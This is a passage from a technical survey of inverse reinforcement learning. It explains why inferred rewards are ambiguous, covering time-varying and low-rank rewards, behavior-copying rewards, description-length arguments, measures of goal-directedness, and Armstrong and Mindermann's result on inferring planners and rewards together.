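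The replacement reward need not belong to the original's shaping class, so the guarantee covers only the environment whose transition probabilities the constraint uses. If those probabilities changed, an agent with the designed reward might stop short of the goal. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) extends the approach to a teacher who watches the learner and redesigns the reward as the learner's policy improves. The sparse reward is then a temporary teaching aid, and the teacher still needs to know the intended reward from the start.

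## Rewards that change rarely or use few components

A reward can also be simple in how it changes over time. Someone in the corridor might want the east end for 25 steps and then the west end for another 25. Giving each segment its own reward worked for the simulated snake, but only because the experimenters supplied the times when its goal changed. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, infer such times from behavior. They study two assumptions, one that the reward changes as few times as possible and the other that it always mixes the same few unknown components.

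### All the rewards that fit

The demonstrator acts for T steps and has a reward r_t(s, a) at step t. As in maximum-entropy IRL, they value some randomness, so they take action a with probability

π_t(a|s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s)).

Here Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + γE[V_{t+1}(s')] is the long-run worth of the action, and V_t(s) = log Σ_a exp Q_t(s, a) is the value of the state. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

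r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a|s) − γE[ν_{t+1}(s')] + ν_t(s),

with ν equal to V. But the formula gives a reward that fits for any function ν, as long as ν is zero after the last step. To see why, work backward. At the last step, Q = log π + ν. The probabilities sum to 1, so the logarithm of the summed exponentials is just ν. That makes ν the value of the state and π the resulting policy, and the same argument then applies one step earlier.

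For a reward that never changes, ν is the one free potential per state that Cao and colleagues found. A reward that changes over time has a free potential for each state at every step. In a 5×5 grid with five actions and 50 steps, the reward has 6,250 entries. The policy provides 5,000 independent numbers, which leaves 1,250 degrees of freedom that no amount of data can determine.

Setting ν to zero gives the reward r_t = log π_t, which depends only on how often the demonstrator takes each action. An agent with this reward has no reason to plan, because every state is worth the same. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods tacitly assume such a short-sighted demonstrator.

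The choice of ν also affects how often the reward seems to change. As step 25 approaches, a corridor demonstrator who foresees the change of goal starts heading west early, so their action probabilities differ from one step to the next. The reward changes at all those steps if ν is zero, but only once if ν equals the demonstrator's actual values.

### The fewest switches

A switch is a step at which r_{t+1} − r_t is not zero, so the first prior is an L0 count of changes in the reward rather than of its entries. Shehab and colleagues can minimize this count directly instead of using an L1 approximation. A constant reward fits a stretch of steps if and only if a system of linear equations has a solution, which a computer can check quickly.

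Their algorithm starts at the last step and uses bisection to find the longest stretch ending there that one constant reward can explain, which takes about six tests for 50 steps. Bisection works because a reward that explains a stretch also explains any part of it. The algorithm then records a switch at the start of the stretch, keeps the values ν there, and repeats the search on the earlier steps.

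This greedy search finds the smallest possible number of switches. Suppose another sequence of rewards also explains the behavior. Its last stretch can't reach further back than the greedy one, so its last switch comes no earlier. If its next-to-last switch came earlier than the greedy one, the stretch between its last two switches would contain the whole corresponding greedy stretch plus the step before it, and the search has already shown that no constant reward explains those steps together. The same argument applies to each earlier switch, so the other sequence needs at least as many switches.

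One gap remains. The algorithm tests each stretch with a single set of end values, the ones kept from the stretch after it, and other end values might conceivably have allowed a longer stretch. Potential shaping rules this out. To replace one set of end values with another, add the difference φ(s) to ν at every step of the stretch. The reward then changes by φ(s) − γE[φ(s')], which is the same at every step, so it stays constant. (The printed proof changes the reward only at the last step, which would create a new switch, but this correction saves the theorem.)

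The same argument shows what happens if the demonstrator doesn't foresee the change of goal. Someone who wants the east end, and doesn't know they will later want the west end, won't start heading west early. The algorithm can still find the switch, but because it assumes foresight, it accounts for the missing early move by adding reward for going east. This added reward is a form of shaping that doesn't mislead an agent that keeps the first reward forever, but it misstates how much the demonstrator cared about each move.

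### Counting switches with limited data

The first experiment used a 5×5 grid and 50 steps, and the reward switched at five random times. Shehab and colleagues drew the first reward at random, giving every state and action a number between 0 and 1. At each switch they added random amounts to all entries, up to 0.1 at first and up to 0.4 by the end. The table gives averages over ten such rewards. The agreement score compares the inferred intervals with the true ones. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random division.

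| Trajectories | Switches found | Agreement with true intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.393 |
| 400,000 | 2.0 | 0.566 |
| 800,000 | 3.0 | 0.674 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.726 |
| 2,000,000 | 4.1 | 0.881 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.968 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.000 |
| Exact policy | 5.0 | 1.000 |

The undercounting comes from the allowance for sampling error. With estimated probabilities, the linear equations would almost never hold exactly, so the method accepts any reward that matches each log probability to within

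ε/(p − ε), where ε = √(ln(2/(1 − δ)) / 2n).

Here p is the estimated probability of the action, n is the number of visits to that state at that step, and δ is the confidence level, set to 0.9999. If visits are spread evenly over the grid, 200,000 trajectories give 8,000 visits per square at each step. For an action the demonstrator takes a fifth of the time, the tolerance is about 0.14, which is more than the largest change at the first switch. With 8,000,000 trajectories, it is about 0.02.

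The tolerance almost always includes the true policy. When it does, the true sequence of rewards is among the candidates, so the minimum number of reward changes can't exceed five. Shehab and colleagues present it as a strength that the method gives a simpler explanation when the data are less certain. But this could easily mislead a reader who wants to know about the demonstrator, because from 200,000 trajectories the method finds about one change in the demonstrator's reward when there were actually five.

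The experiment also favored the prior, because the true rewards were constant between a few switches. It shows that the algorithm can find such switches, but not how often real preferences behave this way. The scores cover only the timing of the switches, not the rewards between them.

### When preferences drift

Suppose someone chooses between tea and coffee 50 times, and the reward for tea minus the reward for coffee falls steadily from 0.5 to −0.5. The reward changes at every step, so an observer who knows the exact policy finds 49 switches, the most possible. With a tolerance of 0.02 on each log probability, one constant reward can cover four choices in a row, and the method finds 12 switches. With a tolerance of 0.14, it finds one. (These counts assume that the estimated probabilities happen to be right.)

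In the last case, the method describes a tea drinker who suddenly became a coffee drinker, although the change was not sudden. The number of switches it infers depends on the amount of data. An agent that acted on this reward would choose the right drink most often at the beginning and end, but at various points in between it would be too sure of its choice or not sure enough.

### Few unknown components

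The second prior suits gradual change better. It assumes that

r_t(s, a) = α_{1,t}u₁(s, a) + … + α_{K,t}u_K(s, a),

where the components u₁ to u_K never change but their weights can change at every step. The tea drinker needs just one component, however smoothly the preference drifts.

Searching for the components and weights together is hard because the formula multiplies one unknown by another. Shehab and colleagues instead build a matrix whose columns are the rewards at each step. If K components suffice, the matrix has rank at most K, so they look for the lowest-rank matrix that fits the policy. Singular values measure how strongly each independent pattern contributes to the matrix, and the rank is the number of them that are nonzero. Because minimizing the rank is still hard, they minimize the sum of the singular values, called the nuclear norm, just as one minimizes the L1 norm in place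 of an L0 count.

A low rank doesn't identify the components. A reward of 1 for being at home and 2 for being at the water can also be written as 1.5 times "home plus water" plus 0.5 times "water minus home". Both descriptions use two components and give the same matrix. Shehab and colleagues aligned their components with the true ones before comparing them. The close match in their plots therefore shows that the method found the right space of rewards, but an observer who didn't know the true components couldn't have identified "home" and "water" as the motives.

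The prior can also merge two motives into one, even with perfect data. Suppose a person's liking for tea and for coffee vary independently. Choices between the two reveal only the difference in liking, so one component is enough to fit them. The nuclear norm then selects a reward that is positive for one drink and equally negative for the other. If the tea runs out and the choice is between coffee and nothing, with nothing worth 0, an agent with this reward will tend to refuse coffee whenever it would have preferred tea, even though the person may have liked both.

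### Transfer to changed grids

Shehab and colleagues tested whether the low-rank reward predicts behavior in new conditions. The true reward had a home component and a water component, whose weights followed a random walk over 50 steps. The researchers learned rewards from the exact policy in an open grid, then computed the best policies for those rewards in two other grids, one with added walls and one with sticky squares, where each action has an 80% chance of failing to move the agent.

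One baseline was standard maximum-entropy IRL, which learns a single constant reward and here received the true features. The other, from Ashwood, Jha and Pillow's *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, also adds up a few reward maps with changing weights but assumes that the weights follow a random walk. The scores are log-likelihoods of trajectories from an agent with the true reward, so numbers nearer 0 are better.

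| Source of the policy | Blocked grid | Sticky grid |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Low-rank reward | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Old policy, reused without change | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |
| Random-walk weights | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| One constant reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |

The low-rank reward came close to the true one in both grids, which is better evidence than a match in the original grid would be. It also did better than reusing the old policy. The constant reward did no better than the old policy in either grid, and the random-walk method did no better in the blocked one.

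But the true reward had exactly two components, which is what the prior favors. The random-walk baseline had the same advantage and even the right model of the weights, but its model of the agent may have hurt it. Ashwood and colleagues define the baseline so that the agent acts at each moment as if its current reward will last forever, whereas the demonstrator in this test foresaw every change. The fewest-switches prior was not tested for transfer.

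### Mice and people steering robots

Several groups have fitted changing rewards to recordings of ten thirsty mice that explored a maze of 127 nodes in the dark for seven hours. One node supplied water, at most once every 90 seconds. Ashwood and colleagues selected 200 similar trajectories and found two reward maps, one for water and one for home. The home map overtook the water map after about six seconds. The switch-counting method would need far more data, because for an action that the animal takes a fifth of the time, its error bound becomes finite only after about 124 visits to the same node at the same time step.

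In *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues fitted rewards that switch abruptly. Their model predicted held-out behavior in the maze better than the model with drifting rewards, and they concluded that a step function describes changes of intention better than a smooth curve. However, in a simulated grid, their method also did better when both models had a single constant reward, so some of its advantage in the maze may come from how it solves for rewards.

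Whether a reward appears to switch also depends on what the observer includes in the state. A mouse that always wants to drink when thirsty has one constant preference if the state includes thirst, but its preferences seem to keep changing if the state leaves thirst out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divided the maze data into 238 stretches of 500 moves and found three modes, called water, home and explore. When the model let the reward depend on the previous location as well as the current one, and let switches depend on location, the modes lasted a reasonable time. Simpler versions switched rapidly, and some of their "water" segments included no visit to the water.

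Studies of real animals have no true reward to compare with, so they mostly judge inferred rewards by how well they predict behavior and whether they make sense. For example, *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025), which covers both maze navigation and free movement, checks its rewards by plotting them. Ke and colleagues had some outside evidence from a second set of mice, which wandered an empty arena while researchers recorded dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. For two of the five inferred modes, the rewards correlated with dopamine levels at 0.40 and 0.48, which is moderate support for those two rewards.

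Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network to estimate, from the history of behavior, which of K rewards is active. For the mice, they added an L1 penalty on changes in these estimates from one step to the next, and a second smoothness penalty. They also applied the model, without the penalties, to recordings of people steering robot arms by remote control. The table gives the log-likelihood of held-out behavior.

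| Number of rewards | Mice | People steering robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | −2.522 |
| 2 | −0.760 | −1.813 |
| 3 | −0.646 | −1.430 |
| 4 | −0.587 | −1.166 |
| 5 | −0.546 | −0.969 |
| 6 | −0.521 | −0.824 |

Prediction improved with every added reward, so prediction accuracy alone could not justify a small number. Sheng and colleagues chose three rewards for the mice, partly because the task had two obvious goals and the third reward could represent exploration. They chose four for the robot data, where the segments seemed to show approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. With five or more, the segments became too short to name.

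These are sensible choices for a readable summary, but they don't establish how many motives the mice or the people had. The extra rewards may be real short-lived goals, but they may also make up for something the model leaves out, such as memory or habitual mistakes, since a model with more rewards can fit the behavior they produce.

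## Rewards that only copy the demonstrated behavior

A reward with enough detail can fit any deterministic behavior. In the extreme case, it pays the demonstrator for doing whatever they did. If π is the demonstrated policy, the behavior-copying reward is

R_π(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines this reward in a setting where the observer knows neither the demonstrator's reward nor its planner (the map from a reward to a policy). But R_π is still a problem if the observer knows that the demonstrator plans perfectly.

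An agent that follows π earns 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ). Any other action earns 0, and the agent can't make up the loss later because no step can earn more than 1. So π is the only optimal policy, whatever the transition probabilities and discount factor, and the feasible set for any deterministic demonstrator π contains R_π.

In the corridor, R_π is 1 for going right and 0 for going left. Subtracting 1 everywhere turns it into a penalty of 1 for each move left. The shaped version of the east-end reward also penalizes moves left, but no potential turns one reward into the other, even with rescaling. Under R_π every state is worth 10, so the agent has no reason to prefer one state to another.

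R_π also fits behavior that contains mistakes. If someone heading for a shop takes a needlessly long route, an observer who assumes perfect planning must discard the reward for reaching the shop, but can keep R_π because it rewards the detour too.

### How simple copying is

On a 10×10 grid with five actions (the four directions and staying put), R_π has 100 nonzero state-action entries, one per square. A reward of 1 for being in the single goal square has five such entries, one for each action there. A preference for few nonzero entries therefore favors the goal reward over R_π.

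The L1 norms are also 100 and 5, but their order can reverse when a required margin sets the scale of the rewards, as it does in Komanduru and Honorio's program. For example, suppose a corridor has n states, γ = 0.9, and going right must be worth at least 1 more than going left in every state. R_π meets this requirement with an L1 norm of n. The east-end reward has its smallest margin at the west end, so it needs a norm of 2/0.9ⁿ⁻¹, where the 2 counts both actions in the last state. With five states, the east-end reward's norm is 3.0 and R_π's is 5. With thirty states, they are 42 and 30, because discounting weakens a distant reward while R_π gives its reward immediately.

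A prior over goals of the form "reach this state" gives R_π no weight at all. A prior over description lengths can hardly exclude it. Let R* be the demonstrator's true reward. One way to describe R_π is "1 for doing what an optimizer of R* would do here". A program for R_π then needs only the program for R* and some fixed instructions that run the planner and compare its action with a. If the program has free access to the environment M and the planner p,

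K(R_π | M, p) ≤ K(R* | M, p) + c,

where K is the description length and c depends on neither R* nor M. (If R* leaves ties, the planner must break them by a fixed rule.) The same argument works for any other reward that fits, so R_π is always within c bits of the shortest one.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that c is small because applying a planner to a reward and turning a policy into R_π are both short operations in any reasonable programming language. They concede that someone could design a language in which these operations are very long, and that nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. Under a prior that halves the probability for each extra bit, R* is at most 2ᶜ times as probable as R_π. Further demonstrations in the same environment don't change this ratio, because both rewards predict the same actions.

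A reward that only copies the demonstrated behavior can also be much shorter to describe than the intended reward. Someone may take a pill every morning because of complicated preferences about pain, side effects and long life. A reward of 1 for taking the pill in the morning is far shorter than any description of those preferences, but a machine with that reward would keep giving out pills after the illness was cured.

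The bound depends on giving the program access to the environment. For a 10×10 maze with exactly one route between any two squares, there are about 5.7 × 10⁴² possible layouts, so specifying one takes about 142 bits. A policy that heads for the goal from every square reveals every passage, so for nearly all of these mazes, a program without the map needs roughly 142 bits to output R_π. Naming the goal square takes log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits. An observer who assigns probabilities to rewards before seeing the maze will therefore strongly favor the goal reward over R_π, while one who treats the map as given will barely distinguish the two.

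### A new wall and a new shortcut

Copying and goal-seeking lead to different behavior once the environment changes. Suppose the five-state corridor has a second lane beside it, agents can move between the lanes, and the demonstrator always goes right in the original lane. A wall is then added across the original lane between states 3 and 4. An agent whose goal is the east end of the original lane goes around the wall through the second lane, which takes four steps from state 3. An agent that gets a reward of 1 each time it chooses to go right stays at the wall and keeps pushing, because every push earns 1 and the two sideways steps of the detour would earn nothing.

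Psychologists use the opposite change, a new shortcut, to study how people tell habits from plans. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) showed 264 adults a map on which someone took the same route home from work either two or eight times. When a shortcut then opened, 94% of those who had seen two trips predicted that the traveler would take it, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. So people mostly assume that the traveler has a goal, but slightly less often after seeing more repetitions. They may assume it too readily, since Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most participants overlooked half of the new shortcuts.

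They also describe a classic experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then paired the food with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats kept pressing. R_π predicts the extensively trained rats' behavior better than a reward for eating does. It would still be odd to conclude that these rats wanted to press levers, so a copying reward isn't necessarily the intended one even when it predicts behavior correctly in a changed situation.

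For an engineer who wants a machine to repeat a demonstration in the same environment, copying can be the right choice. Ciosek (2021), in *Imitation Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, analyzes an algorithm that gives a reward of 1 for every state-action pair in the recorded demonstrations and 0 for everything else. Unlike R_π, this reward is 0 throughout the states that the expert never visited, so an agent that strays has a reason to return to the expert's path. Ciosek proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's average true reward per step is within η of the expert's if the record contains at least

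N = max{800n, 450 ln(2/δ)} · τ³/η²

steps. Here n is the number of states, and τ measures how long the expert's behavior takes to become independent of its starting point. The guarantee covers every true reward with values between 0 and 1, so nobody has to find out which one the expert has. It does require a deterministic expert, because any fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy and so cannot force an agent to randomize.

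### Counting the bits for one path

A single path allows an exact comparison between a goal and a list of actions. Suppose someone walks from the lower-left corner of the 10×10 grid to the upper-right corner in 18 steps, nine right and nine up in some order. A two-part code first states an explanation of the path, then specifies whatever the explanation leaves open.

Naming the goal takes about 6.6 bits. There are 18!/(9! · 9!) = 48,620 shortest paths to it, so specifying one takes another log₂ 48,620 ≈ 15.6 bits, for a total of 22.2 bits. Listing the 18 actions instead takes 18 × log₂ 5 ≈ 41.8 bits, since each is one of five possible actions. The description that uses the goal is therefore 19.6 bits shorter. If both explanations were equally probable before the path was observed, the goal is about 785,000 times as probable as the list afterward.

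But copying can also be described without the list. In a language with a planner, "do what someone heading for that corner would do" takes 22.2 bits plus c, so whenever c is below 19.6, copying takes only c bits more than the intended reward.

If the path is regular, copying it can even take fewer bits than the goal explanation. Suppose the walker goes nine squares right and then nine up. A code for straight stretches needs log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits for each direction and log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits for each length, so two stretches take 11.0 bits, half as many as the goal explanation. A staircase takes only 7.8 bits, because "right, up, nine times" needs just two actions and one count.

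The number of bits needed to specify a path under the goal also depends on how the walker breaks ties. Instead of picking a whole path at random, they might toss a coin at every square where right and up are equally good. Going nine squares right and then nine up takes nine tosses, because the walker has no choice left after reaching the right-hand edge, while the staircase takes seventeen.

| Path | Goal, random shortest path | Goal, coin toss at each tie | List of actions | Short habit |
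|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine right, nine up | 22.2 | 15.6 | 41.8 | 11.0 |
| Right, up, nine times | 22.2 | 23.6 | 41.8 | 7.8 |
| Average shortest path | 22.2 | 22.8 | 41.8 | 54.9 (as straight stretches) |

These figures exclude the few bits needed to specify which kind of code is used. Only 18 of the 48,620 shortest paths have three or fewer straight stretches, so a walker who picks a shortest path at random will almost never pick a regular one.

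But people who are going somewhere often walk in straight lines, and the goal explanation can include a habit too. "Head for that corner, and go right when there is a choice" takes 6.6 bits for the corner and 2.3 for the preferred direction. The total of 9.0 bits is less than the 11.0 for the habit alone. So which explanation is shorter depends on what the observer assumes about tie-breaking, although the walker may want to reach the corner in either case.

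### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this kind of comparison into a test of whether a goal or a mechanism better describes a system. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a thing by its physical workings and treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally short. The network that selects moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easier to describe briefly by its goal, which is to win at Go, because a mechanical description would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers.

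The test compares two mixtures. The device mixture M_d adds up the probabilities that many input-output rules give to the observed actions, each multiplied by a prior weight. The agent mixture M_g does the same for agents with different utility functions (another term for rewards). With equal prior probability for the two mixtures, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The ideal weights for devices would be 2 to the power of minus the description length. Orseau and colleagues point out that these weights also cover programs that run a planner on a goal, so describing any agent as a device adds at most a fixed number of bits. This number is the constant c in another setting. They suggest reducing the problem by penalizing computing time as well as length. But if agents' planning carries no penalty, and every device can be rewritten as an agent, then everything may look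 like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for each bit of a goal.

Their experiments avoid both problems by limiting which devices and agents are considered. The experimenters moved a triangle around a gridworld containing walls and four colored balloons. A device responds only to its last action and whatever is in front of it, which gives 24 situations. After seeing the same response n times in a situation, and no other response, the device mixture predicts that response next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 4). An agent has one of four goals, one per balloon. At each step, it takes a best action with some unknown probability, choosing evenly among any that tie.

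The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each trajectory's probability, so lower is better and a gap of 1 changes the odds by a factor of 2.7.

| Trajectory | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
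| Turning whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Toward magenta, then to green, one fixed goal | 64.49 | 92.14 | device |
| The same trajectory, goal may switch | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | device, with probability 0.92 |

Most of these verdicts agree with common sense. The slow trip to the blue balloon counts as goal-seeking because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. The verdict on the change of direction depends on which goals the observer allows, as well as on the behavior. The change looks mechanical if the agent must keep one goal, but clearly purposeful if it may switch goals.

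The restriction to four balloons matters for the same reason. Orseau and colleagues say the wall-following triangle might be described as wanting to avoid walls, but the list of goals did not include that one or any reward for copying behavior. If it had included behavior-copying rewards, each device rule would have had a matching agent that earned 1 for obeying the rule, and the two could not have been told apart by their behavior. The experiment also had no intended reward to recover, since the experimenters dictated every move.

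### Later measures of goal-directedness

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a general version of this difficulty. They model a goal as an event whose probability the system tries to maximize, and let the observer attribute both a goal and beliefs about the environment. Every deterministic behavior is then the only optimal one for some combination of goal and beliefs. For example, the observer can always choose a combination in which the system fails forever unless it acts exactly as it does. They present this as a challenge for tests like the one in *Agents and Devices*. They doubt such an explanation would often be useful, but their framework cannot rank it below a better one.

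*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) ranks explanations by how well they predict. For a given utility function, it considers agents at every level of competence, selects the one that best predicts the observed actions, and measures how much better that agent predicts than random guessing. On the 18-step path, random guessing leaves 41.8 bits of uncertainty about the actions. A competent agent heading for the corner leaves 15.6 bits, so the corner scores 26.2. A utility function that rewards exactly those 18 actions leaves none, so it scores 41.8, the maximum.

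MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that every deterministic policy gets the top score relative to its own actions, and they mention two remedies. The first is to penalize complicated utilities. Subtracting 6.6 bits for the corner and 41.8 for the list leaves 19.6 and 0, the same gap as in the two-part code. The second, which they adopt, is to consider only utilities over variables other than actions, such as states. This may exclude very little in a small environment. In the corridor, rewards on states can make all but two of the deterministic policies strictly optimal.

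One of their experiments shows a milder form of copying. In a windy 4×10 grid with a cliff, they enlarged the goal region step by step and computed an optimal policy each time. As the goal became easier, the policy's score relative to the true reward fell, but the best score they found by searching over utilities on states stayed high. The policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility that rewarded only those squares predicted it better than the true reward did. An observer who took the best-scoring utility as the intended one would conclude that the agent didn't care about the other goal squares.

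Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, use sparsity to exclude what they call "convoluted, degenerate" rewards. They ask how much more likely one is to get a given policy by optimizing a random sparse reward than by drawing a policy at random. In random environments with ten states and four actions, their classifiers could separate optimized policies from random ones, and the most informative feature was whether a policy stayed put. But the classifiers could not adequately separate policies optimized for sparse rewards from those optimized for dense ones. A sparsity prior excludes R_π, but it may attribute behavior to a sparse reward when a dense one produced it.

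*Agents and Devices* treats whether a system is an agent or a device as relative to the observer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. A more practical response is to ask which description predicts the system's behavior in new circumstances.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested short programs in this way. Its method, ROTE, has a language model write many concise Python programs that might explain someone's actions, then weights each program by how well it fits. In a gridworld with walls and colored blocks, ROTE predicted ten scripted agents more accurately than a method that infers beliefs and goals. Given 20 steps of a scripted agent's behavior in one grid, ROTE also predicted the next ten steps in a different grid better than the competing methods, though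 less accurately than in the original grid.

ROTE also outperformed the other methods when people controlled the moves, but they were acting out the same ten scripts, which suits a method that looks for scripts. It predicted some repetitive routines better than human observers did, including moving in an L-shape, which resembles "nine right, nine up". Human observers were much better at predicting someone who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

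Unlike R_π, which records one action for each state, these programs can adjust when the walls move. The rule "Move up if possible, otherwise down" applies wherever the walls are, and a program may also contain a search for a goal. The programs' success in new grids is therefore evidence for short rules that respond to the surroundings, not for copying state by state.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies a similar test to an agent built on a language model. It compares the agent's actions with an optimal policy, changes the environment in controlled ways, and sets tasks with several goals. It also probes the agent's internal representations, which provide evidence that behavior in a single environment can't. MacDermott and colleagues had suggested looking inside networks for the same reason, since how a network computes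 its actions might reveal which outcomes it is directed toward even when several utilities predict those actions equally well.

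## Description length when the demonstrator may be irrational

An observer who assumes that people plan perfectly, or make random mistakes of a known kind, can learn a good deal about what they want from what they do. But people also make systematic mistakes, which can mislead such an observer. Suppose the person who always goes right in the corridor likes the west end but walks away from it every time because they are holding the map upside down.

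Armstrong and Mindermann consider an observer who has to infer the planner along with the reward. They write the demonstrator's policy as

π = p(R),

where R is the reward and p is the planner, which includes all the person's skill and all their biases. R can be any assignment of numbers between −1 and 1 to states and actions, and p can be any map from rewards to deterministic policies. The observer knows the environment and the whole policy. Since a state can include everything that has happened so far, the policy can cover what the person would do in any situation, and nothing they do will surprise the observer. Further observation therefore can't remove any ambiguity that remains. By contrast, watching a perfectly rational demonstrator in many environments does reduce the kind of ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied.

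### Every reward fits some planner

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward R, some planner maps R to π. The proof uses the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π.

Suppose the observer in the corridor example considers N possible rewards. A planner assigns one of the 32 deterministic policies to each reward, so there are 32ᴺ planners, and exactly one in 32 of them assigns "always go right" to any given reward. If the observer initially considers all planners equally probable, this behavior has probability 1/32 under every reward, so watching the demonstrator does not change the observer's beliefs about the reward.

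Regret measures the damage a machine could do by acting on a wrong guess about the reward. A policy's regret under a reward is the best policy's value minus its own. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward is at least half the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward. Armstrong and Mindermann take this bound from Everitt and colleagues (2017), who studied agents that see a corrupted reward signal.

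There is a short proof for the present setting, because the negative of every allowed reward is also allowed. Let M be the largest possible regret, and let R be a reward under which some policy reaches it. For any policy π,

Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = [V_R(best) − V_R(π)] + [V_R(π) − V_R(worst)] = M,

because the best policy for −R is the worst one for R. The two regrets add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more.

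With γ = 0.9, the discounted total in the corridor can range from −10 to 10, so M is 20 and every policy risks losing at least 10. A machine with a deterministic policy risks losing the full 20, since the true reward might be −1 for every action it takes and 1 for every other action.

This bound assumes that the observer knows nothing about the planner, and one would expect such an observer to do badly. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), one referee objected that this part of the paper was not new and urged more emphasis on the paper's other claim, that a preference for simplicity doesn't help.

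### Three short explanations

A preference for simple hypotheses is the usual escape from results of this kind. It might seem to work here too, since "likes the west end but holds the map upside down" is longer than "likes the east end". Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by K(p, R), the description length of the planner and the reward together. They then construct three pairs, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy π:

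- **An indifferent planner with a reward of zero.** The planner outputs π whatever the reward is.
- **A greedy planner with the behavior-copying reward.** The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, which under R_π is always the one that π takes.
- **An anti-greedy planner with the negative of that reward.** The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and doing what π does earns −1.

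In the corridor, these describe someone who goes right without wanting anything, someone who wants to go right, and someone who hates going right but does it at every step. A machine that maximized the zero reward might do anything. Maximizing the copying reward would make it go right forever, and maximizing the negative of that reward would make it go left forever. In a short talk, Armstrong gives "humans are fully rational" as typical of the simplest explanations of human behavior. The copying reward is an extreme case of this explanation, because it treats every action as exactly what the person wanted.

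Armstrong and Mindermann prove that these pairs are nearly as short as possible by showing how to build each one from any pair (p, R) that fits. Applying p to R gives π. Wrapping π in a planner that ignores its input, and pairing that planner with a reward of zero, gives the indifferent pair. Turning π into R_π and pairing it with the greedy planner gives the copying pair. Negating both parts of the copying pair gives the anti-greedy pair. Each step should be short. The greedy planner, for example, is a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions.

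They define the F-complexity of a language as the largest number of bits that any of these conversions can add:

max [K(F(p, R)) − K(p, R)],

where the maximum is over all pairs and over four conversions F. Three produce the degenerate pairs, and the fourth negates the planner and the reward of the given pair. A language is c-reasonable if its F-complexity is at most c.

Let (p, R) be the shortest pair that fits π, with length m bits. In a c-reasonable language, each conversion turns (p, R) into a degenerate pair of at most m + c bits, so all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum.

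This proof relies mostly on the definition. Armstrong and Mindermann never say how large c may be, only that it should feel "intuitively low enough". The referee asked for an upper bound on the corresponding constant in an earlier draft, arguing that the result means little if the constant is large.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. A greedy planner has to check the reward of every action, and each check of R_π runs the policy once, so with five actions copying takes about five times as long as following the policy directly. If a measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, the extra penalty is only 2.3 bits. If it adds the running time itself, the penalty may be far larger, but a planner that can read the reward's source code can detect that the reward copies the policy and run the policy just once. The indifferent planner avoids the extra running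 time because it never evaluates the reward.

Penalizing only the length of the reward selects the zero reward, and penalizing only the length of the planner favors the greedy planner. Requiring both parts to be about equally long would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But an observer could then treat the demonstrator as indifferent in some states and as copying in the rest, and change which states are in each group until the lengths match.

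### The opposite reward

The fourth conversion leads to a more dangerous mistake. Define the negative of a planner by −p(R) = p(−R). Then

−p(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the negated planner and the negated reward together fit whatever the original pair fits. A person who likes the east end and plans perfectly behaves exactly like one who hates the east end and plans as badly as possible. Converting twice returns the original pair, so the two lengths differ by at most c in either direction. The actual difference may be a bit or two, since searching for the lowest total is about as easy to program as searching for the highest. A machine that adopted the wrong member of this pair would bring about what the person wants least.

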